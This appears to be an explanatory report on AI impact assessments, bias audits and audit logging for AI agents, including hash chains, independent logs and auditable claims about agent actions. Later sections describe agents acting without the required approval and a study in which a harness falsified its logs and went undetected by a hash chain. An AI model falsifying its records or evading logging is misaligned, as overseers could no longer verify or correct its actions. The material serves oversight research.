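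The frameworks lacked detail about this kind of business. The playlist rule is a harm of allocation, but nobody reading that heading would think to look for a minimum track count. Ashar and colleagues found that the academic terms often seemed too vague to prompt teams to act, even after training. The international standard on impact assessments that followed in 2025 may have the same problem, since its guidance has to suit every industry.

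Teams found it harder to measure harms than to identify them. They lacked baselines, suitable data and an agreed threshold for action. Some had inherited old systems they did not fully understand. Others used another team's data and could not persuade that team to prioritise a fix, much as the benefits office cannot get the spelling of street names changed in the housing register.

Ashar and colleagues report themes rather than counts, so their study is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how much harm the systems caused. They credit the process with some changes, including better recommendations and search, less use of personal data and additional safety mechanisms. They also write that assessments do not always lead to solutions or show visible results. They write as insiders at a company they do not name, though two of them had earlier written about such assessments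 on Spotify's engineering blog. They acknowledge as a limitation that the assessments did not directly involve people who might have experienced the harms.

New York's bias auditors must publish figures that missing data can make misleading. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

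Suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If all were women whom it advanced, it advanced 60 of 120, and the ratio rises to 1. With a published ratio of 0.8, there could therefore be a large disparity or none.

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found that, in audits that disclosed how many applicants this affected, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They recognise that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic make-up as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

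Even as published, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier student investigation had found nearly all ratios above 0.8. These findings can both be true because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. The auditors found differences between groups, but the law does not require employers to act on them.

Some auditors used data that could not have revealed bias. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and these auditors invented applicants and gave them random scores. With enough invented applicants, every group would do about equally well, however the tool treats real people.

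### San José and Amsterdam

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told its staff to test whether software could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise objects including potholes and illegally dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

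The city's privacy office was already working on an impact assessment with the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society, a research group that develops ways to involve affected communities in such reviews. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes what residents told the lab. Many feared that the city would use the system to punish people living in vehicles when those people needed housing or support. Residents also asked what the system was for and whether the city was doing enough about the rents that had pushed people into vehicles.

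While the assessment was under way in 2024, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story on the pilot, and the public reacted angrily. City staff said they would reassess the project, and the city dropped its aim of detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety.

Young and Kneese mostly credit the article, even though their own organisation carried out the assessment. The article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, but it got a response from the city. The assessment also influenced what came next, because residents had named road safety as a priority during the sessions. Nobody can know whether the city would have changed course without the article, since the assessment was unfinished. City staff told the lab that an assessment held in public, or posted earlier, could have answered some of the article's concerns.

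Amsterdam stopped its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, after running its own tests. The city had first put the project through several written reviews. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

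In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered the model disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council had persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but the city went ahead with the project.

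In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model and found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The analysts ran the same test on the city's caseworkers, a comparison that organisations rarely make. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

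The project team knew the city would cancel the model if they could not correct the bias. Reweighting seemed to work until the live pilot. There, the model was instead biased against women and Dutch nationals, and the city shelved it.

Officials had strong reasons to want the model to succeed, having worked on it for years and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. But they had also measured its errors on real applicants and accepted beforehand that bias would end the project. The written reviews included neither such measurements nor such a commitment. Fear of publicity may also have mattered. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the city said it had learned from such cases.

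It is less clear whether applicants were better off afterwards. Without Smart Check, caseworkers again decided whom to investigate, and by the city's own test they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Judging the decision to stop would require comparing the size of the bias and the number of people wrongly investigated under each process. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes drawbacks of switching off another algorithm. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using it to assess personal budget applications, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

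### The objection that reviews become a formality

Critics of impact reviews doubt that an organisation can examine its own system seriously. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The assessor chooses which impacts count.
2. The assessor's employer wants the system approved.
3. Nobody outside can check the result.
4. The review therefore becomes a formality, which the organisation completes without any real chance of changing its plans.

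The first premise is true even of careful assessors. Amsterdam chose to measure whether wrongful investigations fell equally on different groups. That was a reasonable test, but it could not answer the Participation Council's question of whether the city should be scoring every applicant when so few commit fraud. In New York, lawmakers chose what to measure, so an auditor can follow the law exactly and never look at age or disability.

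There is good evidence for the second premise as well. Dutch organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. New York employers who ignore the hiring law face a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. *Null Compliance* points out that a published audit could expose an employer to such a lawsuit, which makes it safer not to know whether its system discriminates. A review can also become a formality when nobody is trying to hide anything. At the streaming company, the main difficulty was a lack of time. Teams were interested in the harms they had identified, but had to weigh that work against other product needs.

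Whether the third premise holds varies most from case to case. A job seeker in New York has no central place to look for audits and no way to tell whether an employer that has published none was required to have one. By contrast, before its pilot began, Amsterdam gave journalists the code and documents they requested. Lighthouse Reports had waited months or years for similar material elsewhere.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two premises alone. Amsterdam chose its own measure of fairness and hoped the model would pass, but abandoned the model when it failed. Defenders of reviews propose four safeguards, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

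The first is publication. On its own it has achieved little in New York, where few employers post anything and job seekers struggle to find or use what is posted. But it gave researchers and the comptroller records to check, and most of what is known about the quality of these audits comes from their work. Published records also need to be kept up to date. Amsterdam edited its register entry in September 2025, almost two years after shelving Smart Check, but left the outdated fairness claims in place.

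Outside reviewers find more problems than internal ones, provided they do not depend on the organisation they review. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one, and the Dutch auditors judged that six of nine government algorithms did not meet basic requirements. But outside reviewers are not always independent. Deloitte approved Smart Check, and Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Even a good outside review does not ensure change, since the city refused to fully investigate the comptroller's findings.

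Participation by affected people has changed the design of systems. In Amsterdam it led to fewer variables, and in San José it helped give the cameras a new purpose. It did not stop either project by itself. Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and work with journalists, although they admit that working with the press can strain the cooperation assessors need to get access to a system.

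The best evidence on the power to stop a system comes from Amsterdam, a single city with an unusually strong fear of scandal. That power is easier to use if someone has decided in advance what result would trigger it. The streaming company's teams asked for such thresholds, along with alerts when a system crossed one. Without a threshold, a team that finds a disparity still has to argue about whether it is large enough to matter, usually with colleagues who want to launch.

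## What an audit log must record

New York's bias auditors could not determine how a hiring tool treated women when nobody had recorded which applicants were women. Later checks on any AI system also depend on its records, and an organisation usually can't collect missing information afterwards. The benefits office therefore has to choose what to log before it knows which cases will go wrong.

### Four kinds of record

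The entries in an audit log have to identify the case, the model and the staff involved in terms that someone outside the engineering team can follow. An application log, by contrast, is kept by engineers to find faults in software. In the benefits office it might contain lines such as "import finished in 41 seconds" or "database connection lost, retrying".

A trace records each step of one run by an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as email, files or databases to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose the office adds an agent that prepares flagged files for caseworkers. Its trace for one file might contain a query to the housing register, the two spellings it returned, a search through the applicant's documents and a summary stating that she had moved twice. A trace can be hundreds of lines long, with most of them irrelevant to any given question.

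A decision record covers a single decision and includes the rule the office applied, who had authority to apply it, the limits of the decision and how to challenge it. The other three records may contain none of this. For example, an audit log can record that a payment stopped at 09:14 but not what entitled the office to stop it.

The trade publication TechTarget similarly distinguishes an audit trail, which shows who or what did something and when, from a "decision trail", which also preserves the evidence, the AI output, and what the human reviewer saw, accepted, rejected or edited. Its main example is hiring. A recruiter who reads an AI summary of an interview still makes the choice, but bases it on a shortened version of what the candidate said. Anyone checking that choice needs the candidate's actual answers as well as the summary.

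### One log entry, field by field

The woman whose move the import counted twice might have applied on 16 June 2026, two weeks after the housing register changed how it writes street names. The table gives an invented log entry for her case. The last column lists what nobody could establish if the office had left out the field in that row.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
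|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | EA-2026-48213 | Whether the score, the opened file and the payment belong to the same applicant |
| Time | Scored 16 June, 09:14; file opened 25 June, 10:02; decided 25 June, 10:21 | How long she waited, and whether the error began before or after the register's change |
| Model version | 4.1, installed 9 March | Which model to rerun to check the score |
| Configuration | Threshold 0.70 | Whether the office followed its own rule that day |
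| Inputs | Twelve values with their sources, including "address changes: 2, housing register import" | Which fact was wrong and where it came from |
| Output | Score 0.74; payment on hold | Whether the model or something else stopped the payment |
| What the caseworker saw | The flag, the score and the twelve values; tenancy agreement opened at 10:09 | Whether she had the means to notice the error |
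| What the caseworker did | Caseworker 117 paid in full | Who decided, and with what result |
| Why | "Tenancy agreement shows one move, not two" | Whether other cleared cases had the same cause |

The configuration field is easy to forget because it rarely changes. Suppose another applicant scored 0.68 that morning and the office paid him automatically. The internal auditor arrives in January 2027, after the threshold has been lowered to 0.65. If the log contains only scores and payments, the office appears to have broken its own rule. With the June threshold in the entry, the auditor can see that the payment was correct.

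The log must also record what the caseworker saw, because this can differ from what the model produced. DWP, for example, withholds the risk rating from its employees. If it logged only the rating and the employee's decision, a later reader might assume that the employee had considered the rating. In the benefits office, a manager who knows that the screen hid the twelve values won't blame caseworkers for missing an error in them.

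The reason matters most when the manager looks at many cases together. After 1 June, caseworkers clear 101 flagged applicants a week, 11 of whom have a double-counted move. If caseworkers type a short reason for each, the manager can find the 11 that mention a miscounted move and take them to whoever runs the import. The manager couldn't pick them out if caseworkers had only chosen "no fraud found" from a menu.

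The office also needs to log the roughly 1,900 applications a week that it pays automatically. Without those entries, a reviewer could not compare the flagged applicants with everyone else, the comparison that revealed the harm to people who had recently moved.

### What software can capture and what people have to write

Software can fill in most of this entry. It already has the case identifier, the times, the twelve values, the score and the threshold, and can save them when the case is scored. It can also record which screen the caseworker opened and which button she pressed.

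Some of these fields still depend on people. The version number is useful only if the provider changes it with every update. Software can show that the tenancy agreement was open for twelve minutes, but not whether the caseworker read it. It also misses a phone call to the applicant, a colleague's advice, or a manager's spoken instruction to clear the backlog by Friday.

Only the caseworker can supply her reason. If typing each reason takes a minute, the 120 flags in an ordinary week would take two hours of staff time. That seems worthwhile when a reason can expose a fault in the import, though a caseworker who has twenty minutes for each file may disagree.

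People must also record decisions about the system itself. The auditor can see from the case entries that the threshold fell from 0.70 to 0.65 on 14 September, but not who allowed the change or how that person expected it to affect applicants.

### Linking technical changes to approvals

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose putting such decisions in the same chronological record as the technical events. Software writes an entry when someone trains, tests or deploys a model, or changes its settings. Staff write three further kinds of entry:

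- An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or within a limited scope.
- An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete or that a licence covers the data.

Each of these entries includes the person responsible, the reasons, the systems it covers, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

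Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with BankGPT, a fictional chatbot that answers customers' mortgage questions. The bank takes a language model from a provider and, with its model risk committee's approval, trains it further on customer service transcripts and mortgage policies. Engineers write its standing instructions, connect it to current rates and eligibility rules, and release it to some web and mobile customers. Loan officers keep formal authority over lending.

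Months later, a customer complains. He followed the chatbot's guidance, but the bank's underwriters told him the mortgage was unsuitable for his income and risk profile. Investigators need to know which model and instructions the chatbot was running when he used it, which customers had access, and who approved this. According to Ojewale and colleagues, investigators at many organisations would have to piece this together from configuration files, engineering tools and emails.

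In the proposed design, entries carry shared identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so investigators can find every entry about BankGPT and put them in order. The invented entries below show what they might find.

| Date | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Approval: pilot with 5 percent of mobile customers, until 30 April | Model risk committee |
| 10 February | Deployment completed | Software |
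| 2 April | Risk waiver: new instructions may run untested for 30 days | Head of digital channels |
| 2 April | Settings changed: new instructions for comparing mortgages | Software |
| 20 May | Rollout changed: all mobile customers | Software |
| 4 June | Customer's conversation | Software |

The release looks orderly in the software entries alone. Together with the human entries, they show that the pilot's approval ended on 30 April and the waiver on 2 May, and that nobody approved the extension to all mobile customers. The bank could also have required approval before every deployment or extension, which would have exposed the problem in May.

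The investigators still would not know why this customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of events does not establish cause, so the bank would have to study the conversation and interview staff. But the trail may not contain the conversation. To protect privacy and save space, the design allows it to hold only a redacted summary of each exchange and a hash (a short code computed from the text), with a pointer to a fuller log elsewhere. If the bank has deleted that log, investigators cannot recover the answer the customer received, though they can reconstruct almost everything else about BankGPT that day.

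The core fields also have no place for an individual customer's case identifier, so the benefits office would have to add it to the free-form "details" field to connect an approval with the people it affected. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source version of the design, which shows that it can work with common software. They leave to future research how auditors and developers use such trails and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

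### Why a list of actions is not enough

Approvals show who allowed a system to run, but not whether anyone could have stopped a particular action. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report on overseeing AI agents, that a longer list of actions would not show this either.

Suppose two offices use agents to send refusal letters. In the first, the software holds each letter for thirty minutes and alerts a caseworker, who can cancel it. In the second, letters leave at once, and the only person with authority to recall them is on holiday. Both logs contain the line "14:02, refusal letter sent, action permitted", which doesn't show whether a person was able to intervene.

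Under Janssen's more general test, a record answers a question only if there is a procedure for working out the true answer from its contents. For yes-or-no questions about specific events, Janssen argues that the record needs a label that connects an event to the relevant legal category. For example, "case closed" might mean a refusal, which the applicant can appeal against, or a withdrawal by the applicant. The record also needs the relation between events on which the answer depends. To show that someone could have intervened, the log would have to include who had authority to stop the letter, when the alert reached that person, and when it became too late to stop it.

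An audit log must also record how information flows between agents. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential documents about a business deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Each has permission for its own action, but a breach occurs if information from the documents ends up in a message. A log that lists the two actions separately cannot show this. The log would need to link each message to its sources, and it would still miss information that a person read on one screen and typed into another.

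Janssen's conclusion follows, but partly because the report assumes that the log lacks the information in question. Janssen accepts that the criterion could be trivial if organisations' records already contain that information. Investigators may also fill gaps from a staff rota or a manual. A planned experiment would give the same cases to three panels of experts. The first would get a plain action log, the second a log that also links events, and the third a log with both links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The report gives no results yet.

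The test also does not cover fairness, which remains a matter for impact reviews.

### Ten questions for a decision record

The preprint *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) derives ten questions from four things a later reader should be able to do with the record of a decision: explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes argues that if a record leaves any of the questions unanswered, at least one of these uses fails.

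Brandes is mainly concerned with labels that people read too broadly, as when "accepted" comes to mean "true". In a benefits office, "flagged" could easily come to mean "fraudulent". The table applies the ten questions, slightly reworded, to the decision to put the woman's payment on hold on 16 June. The last column shows whether the log entry above contains the answer.

| Question | Answer for the hold on her payment | In the log entry? |
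|---|---|---|
| 1. Who asserted what? | The fraud model's score indicated possible fraud | Yes |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | A score is not proof, and nobody had checked the file | No |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | The twelve values | Yes |
| 4. Who or what decided? | An automatic threshold, which the director had approved | Partly |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Hold any application that scores above 0.70; hers scored 0.74 | Yes |
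| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | No payment on this application until a caseworker decides | Partly |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | That she committed fraud; about three in four flagged applicants have not | No |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | The twelve values are correct | No |
| 9. Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored values, model version and threshold | Partly |
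| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | If a value is wrong, she can write to the office's review team | No |

Even a careful log entry leaves four of the questions unanswered. The office would not have to write all four answers afresh each time, because the answer to question 7 is the same for every flag. The office could display that answer on the caseworker's screen, where it would be most useful. Not every event needs a decision record, either. Brandes considers an ordinary log sufficient when nothing was in dispute, which would cover most of the automatic payments.

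### What automatic checks miss

An office that adopted the ten questions would probably want software to check the answers. Brandes tested how much software can check, using an existing machine-readable format for decision records. Brandes started with three fictional records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image for a campaign, and a change in a clinical-trial register, and made 164 versions of them, each with a single defect. A required section was missing in 51, and a field that answers one of the questions was empty in 60. Another 23 lacked a field that their subject area requires, and 30 contained an inconsistency, such as a rule that relied on evidence not listed in the record.

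The format's built-in validation, which checks that the required parts are present and have the right form, rejected the 51 records with a missing section and accepted the other 113. One accepted record had left blank all 19 fields that answer the ten questions. Three additional checks caught the remaining defects. However, Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so these figures don't measure how often validation would catch errors in real records.

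The records that passed every check included the format's own five examples, which came from a template and gave the same route for challenging a decision, whatever its subject. They also included a record that Brandes had falsified by changing a dissenting vote to agreement. A reader would need another record, not written by the decision-maker, to discover that change.

A truthful record of a wrong decision also passed. The system had applied a rule about changes made after a clinical trial had started to a change made before it started. The record was good because someone who had not been there could work through the rule again and find the mistake. It also included where to send an objection.

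Brandes then turned to decision records kept under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and to submit a statement of those reasons to a public database. Brandes judged that the database's 35-field form covers four of the ten questions fully and two partly. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The last gap is less serious because the Act also requires platforms to include information about redress in the notice they send to the user, though Brandes did not examine those notices.

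Platforms did not fully use the fields they had. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, nearly all from 2 November 2026. Every statement identified the platform that decided and the restriction it imposed, but only seven explained what about the item broke the rule. One of the clearest concerned a browser extension that requested two permissions it didn't use. Most of the other 18 repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule.

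One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another said it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that the upload would work. A benefits office that makes its "why" field compulsory should expect some entries like these.

This is early evidence from one independent researcher, who wrote the format, the fictional records and the checks, and wrote the ten questions with that format in mind. A language model graded the 25 statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no second person graded them independently. Partway through, Brandes adopted a stricter reading of the text, which lowers the count from seven to one, and reports both counts.

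The database holds more than 4.7 billion statements, so 25 statements are too few to give a reliable rate. The finding about the form is firmer, because anyone can check it by comparing the form's fields with the ten questions. Brandes did not test whether people understand or challenge decisions better with such records than with ordinary ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act specifies what logs must contain in less detail than either Janssen or Brandes. Its record-keeping provision, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

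Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a benefits system. Janssen points out that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but provide no evidence that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

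Providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Article 19 as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system in use. These duties, like the Act's other rules for such systems, will not apply to the benefits office before December 2027.

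Six months would not be long enough for the office's own audit. The caseworker paid the woman on 25 June 2026, so if the office kept entries only for the minimum period, it could delete this one on 25 December, about a month before the internal auditor arrives. Since the period has to suit the system's purpose, an office that audits once a year has good reason to keep entries for more than a year, within the limits that data protection law places on personal information.

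The limit to logs "under their control" can also leave an entry split between two organisations. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the twelve values and the score, while the office holds the record of what the caseworker saw and did. The two parts can be matched only if both organisations use the same case identifier.

Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, will set common requirements and an information model for recording events, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment. The European draft refers to the international one and covers how providers should use risk management to choose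 which events to log, according to the German engineering association VDE. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

Choosing which events to log by risk should keep logs manageable, but it works only for risks someone has thought of. Nobody in the benefits office expected a change in the spelling of street names to delay payments. Recording every input with its source costs more, but it also helps with faults nobody predicted.

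### Who records what an agent does

With AI agents, the records may come from several companies. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, assigns the record-keeping to three parties (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

The agent's developer builds the logging software, which should capture the agent's inputs, each use of a tool with its settings, the outputs and the results. It should also capture the text in which the agent breaks down its goal or rejects a plan, although that text may not match how the agent arrived at its action. The developer should give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.

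The deployer adapts the logging to its own work, protects the logs from tampering, and sets up monitoring and alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that passes tasks between them) has to keep their records consistent across the organisations involved.

In the benefits office, the developer of the file-preparing agent would have to make sure the trace includes both spellings from the housing register. If the software saved only the agent's summary, the office could not recover them by changing its settings. The office could also lose them by switching off detailed logging to save storage. If a second company's agent wrote the letters to applicants, the operator of the orchestration layer would need to attach the same case identifier to both agents' runs.

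This is guidance, not law, and the division is less clear when one company fills two of the roles. It also leaves the office with a trace that no caseworker can read in twenty minutes. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from OpenAI for an action ledger, a list of the agent's actions for users to check afterwards instead of approving each step. For the woman's file, one line in such a ledger could be enough: "Housing register: two entries found, counted as two moves."

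## Whether a log is unaltered, complete and true

When the benefits office's internal auditor opens the woman's file in January 2027, the log may be misleading even if every field is filled in. A log lacks integrity if someone has changed an entry since it was written, completeness if an event that should be in it is missing, and fidelity if an entry about a decision was false from the start.

A log can have any one of these properties and lack another. Suppose an office seals its log every night so that nobody can change it unnoticed, but technicians use a maintenance screen that writes no entries. The log has integrity but isn't complete. The button that logs "caseworker reviewed full file" can produce a log that is complete but not true, because every refusal has an entry but some entries are false. In another office, a caseworker typed the wrong date and a colleague later overwrote it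 with the right one. The log is now true and complete but lacks integrity, and the auditor can't tell an honest correction from a cover-up. The colleague should have kept the wrong entry and added a new one correcting it.

### How a hash chain exposes an edited entry

A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that produces a given code. In a hash chain, the software computes a code for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

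h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and h_0 is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The table shows three entries from the woman's case. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Entry e_i | Computed from | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 June, 09:14: scored 0.74, payment on hold | h_0 and e_1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 25 June, 10:02: caseworker 117 opened file | 7c1e and e_2 | b04a |
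| 3 | 25 June, 10:21: caseworker 117 paid in full | b04a and e_3 | 59f2 |

Suppose someone changes the date in the first entry to 24 June to hide the nine-day wait. When the auditor recomputes the first hash, the result is e83d, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e.

A person with full access to the system can get round this by replacing 7c1e with e83d and recomputing the other two hashes. The chain then ends in d90b, and the altered log passes its own test. But if the software sent 59f2 to the auditor on the evening of 25 June, the auditor can compare it with d90b and see that someone rewrote the chain. One hash protects every entry before it, because each hash depends on all the earlier ones. The auditor could also use 59f2 to detect that someone had deleted the third entry. The log alone would not show this, because the first two entries would still match their hashes.

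The latest hash must therefore be held by someone who can't edit the log and has no reason to help anyone else edit it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish one hash per batch of entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. This costs $2.30 for 100,000 entries in batches of 100. In their tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. They think a public blockchain is justified when organisations might end up in a dispute and have not agreed on anyone to trust. For an internal audit, they think a hash chain is enough if the office keeps it in storage that prevents overwriting.

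An outside copy protects only the entries that came before it. If the auditor receives a hash each evening, someone can still rewrite the morning's entries at lunchtime. Once an intruder controls the computer that writes the log, Bindschaedler and colleagues can't guarantee that any new entry is true.

### Events that never reach the log

If a technician had also opened the woman's file through the maintenance screen at 10:10 on 25 June, the log would still contain the same three entries and hashes. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software would give the number 3 to the next event it recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design.

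Widely used products have had gaps like this. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build AI agents, did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. The missing actions included changes to who could use an agent and changes to logging itself. A customer who sealed the log every night during those weeks would still have had an incomplete record.

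A separate fault reportedly let users of Microsoft 365 Copilot open and summarise files without creating an audit log entry. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed it on 17 August 2025 but chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that nobody had described a specific harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because customers would have looked for evidence of harm in the audit log, where the relevant entries could be missing.

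### Making a claim that someone can check

To find out whether events are missing, an auditor has to know which events should be there, and organisations often describe their safeguards too loosely to settle this. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, take the example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They call a claim like this auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

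- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for deciding

The claim is contradicted if the records show that any action in its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao and colleagues adapted this approach from professional auditing, where auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

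The firm's claim, rewritten in this form, is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its hash. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

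The agent logs its own actions, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway. Zhao and colleagues vary the evidence available to the auditor.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
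| B | For an email of 4 March, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval | This email complied |
| C | For an email of 6 March to a press address, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window and the gateway logged delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable |
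| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable |

The confirmation in state C shows that the agent's own interface recorded a click under someone's account, but not that a person approved this recipient and this attachment through the server, as P-7 requires. A firm might still offer it as evidence in good faith. The verdict doesn't settle what the account's owner intended, which none of the three records could establish.

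In state D, the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure rather than report a violation, because the approval may have disappeared with the rest of that hour's log. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that was not logged, the log entry may have been lost, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no signature on the agent's log could settle state E. Suppose March could have gone two ways. In the first version, the agent sent two emails and a person approved both. In the second, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both versions, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". One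 well-documented exception is therefore enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it requires records that would have revealed any exception.

The proofs assume that the other parties' records are accurate and that the agent never records an action it didn't take. Real offices may not meet these assumptions. Even state C needs the second one. The gateway shows that the email left, but people also use the agent's account, so the finding that the agent sent it depends on the agent's own entry. Zhao and colleagues invented the case as a teaching example and have not tested their method on real auditors.

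The benefits office might claim that its caseworkers check every flagged application before refusing it. To make this claim auditable, the office could cite the version of the staff manual that requires caseworkers to open every submitted document, and limit the claim to refusals in June 2026. The case software logs refusals, and the document store, which another team runs, logs each time someone opens a document. One refusal with no matching entry in a complete document-store log would contradict the claim. If every refusal had matching entries, the office could say that caseworkers opened the documents, but not that they read them.

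### A second record, kept by someone else

Zhao and colleagues support their argument about signed logs by citing *Hearsay*, a preprint that compared an agent's own log with one kept outside it. In it, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent, calls tools for it and writes its log. They added a hash chain to the log of one coding harness, aider, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 logs, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

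Dai and colleagues detected all 28 by comparing the harness's log with a second log, kept by a separate program that the harness could not control. This program recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Anything that appeared only in the second log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log was an invention or a change.

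They describe this as their easiest test, because they had planted the falsehoods themselves. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules in advance and applied them to new runs with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, using only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless condition. They added more exemptions after seeing the records.

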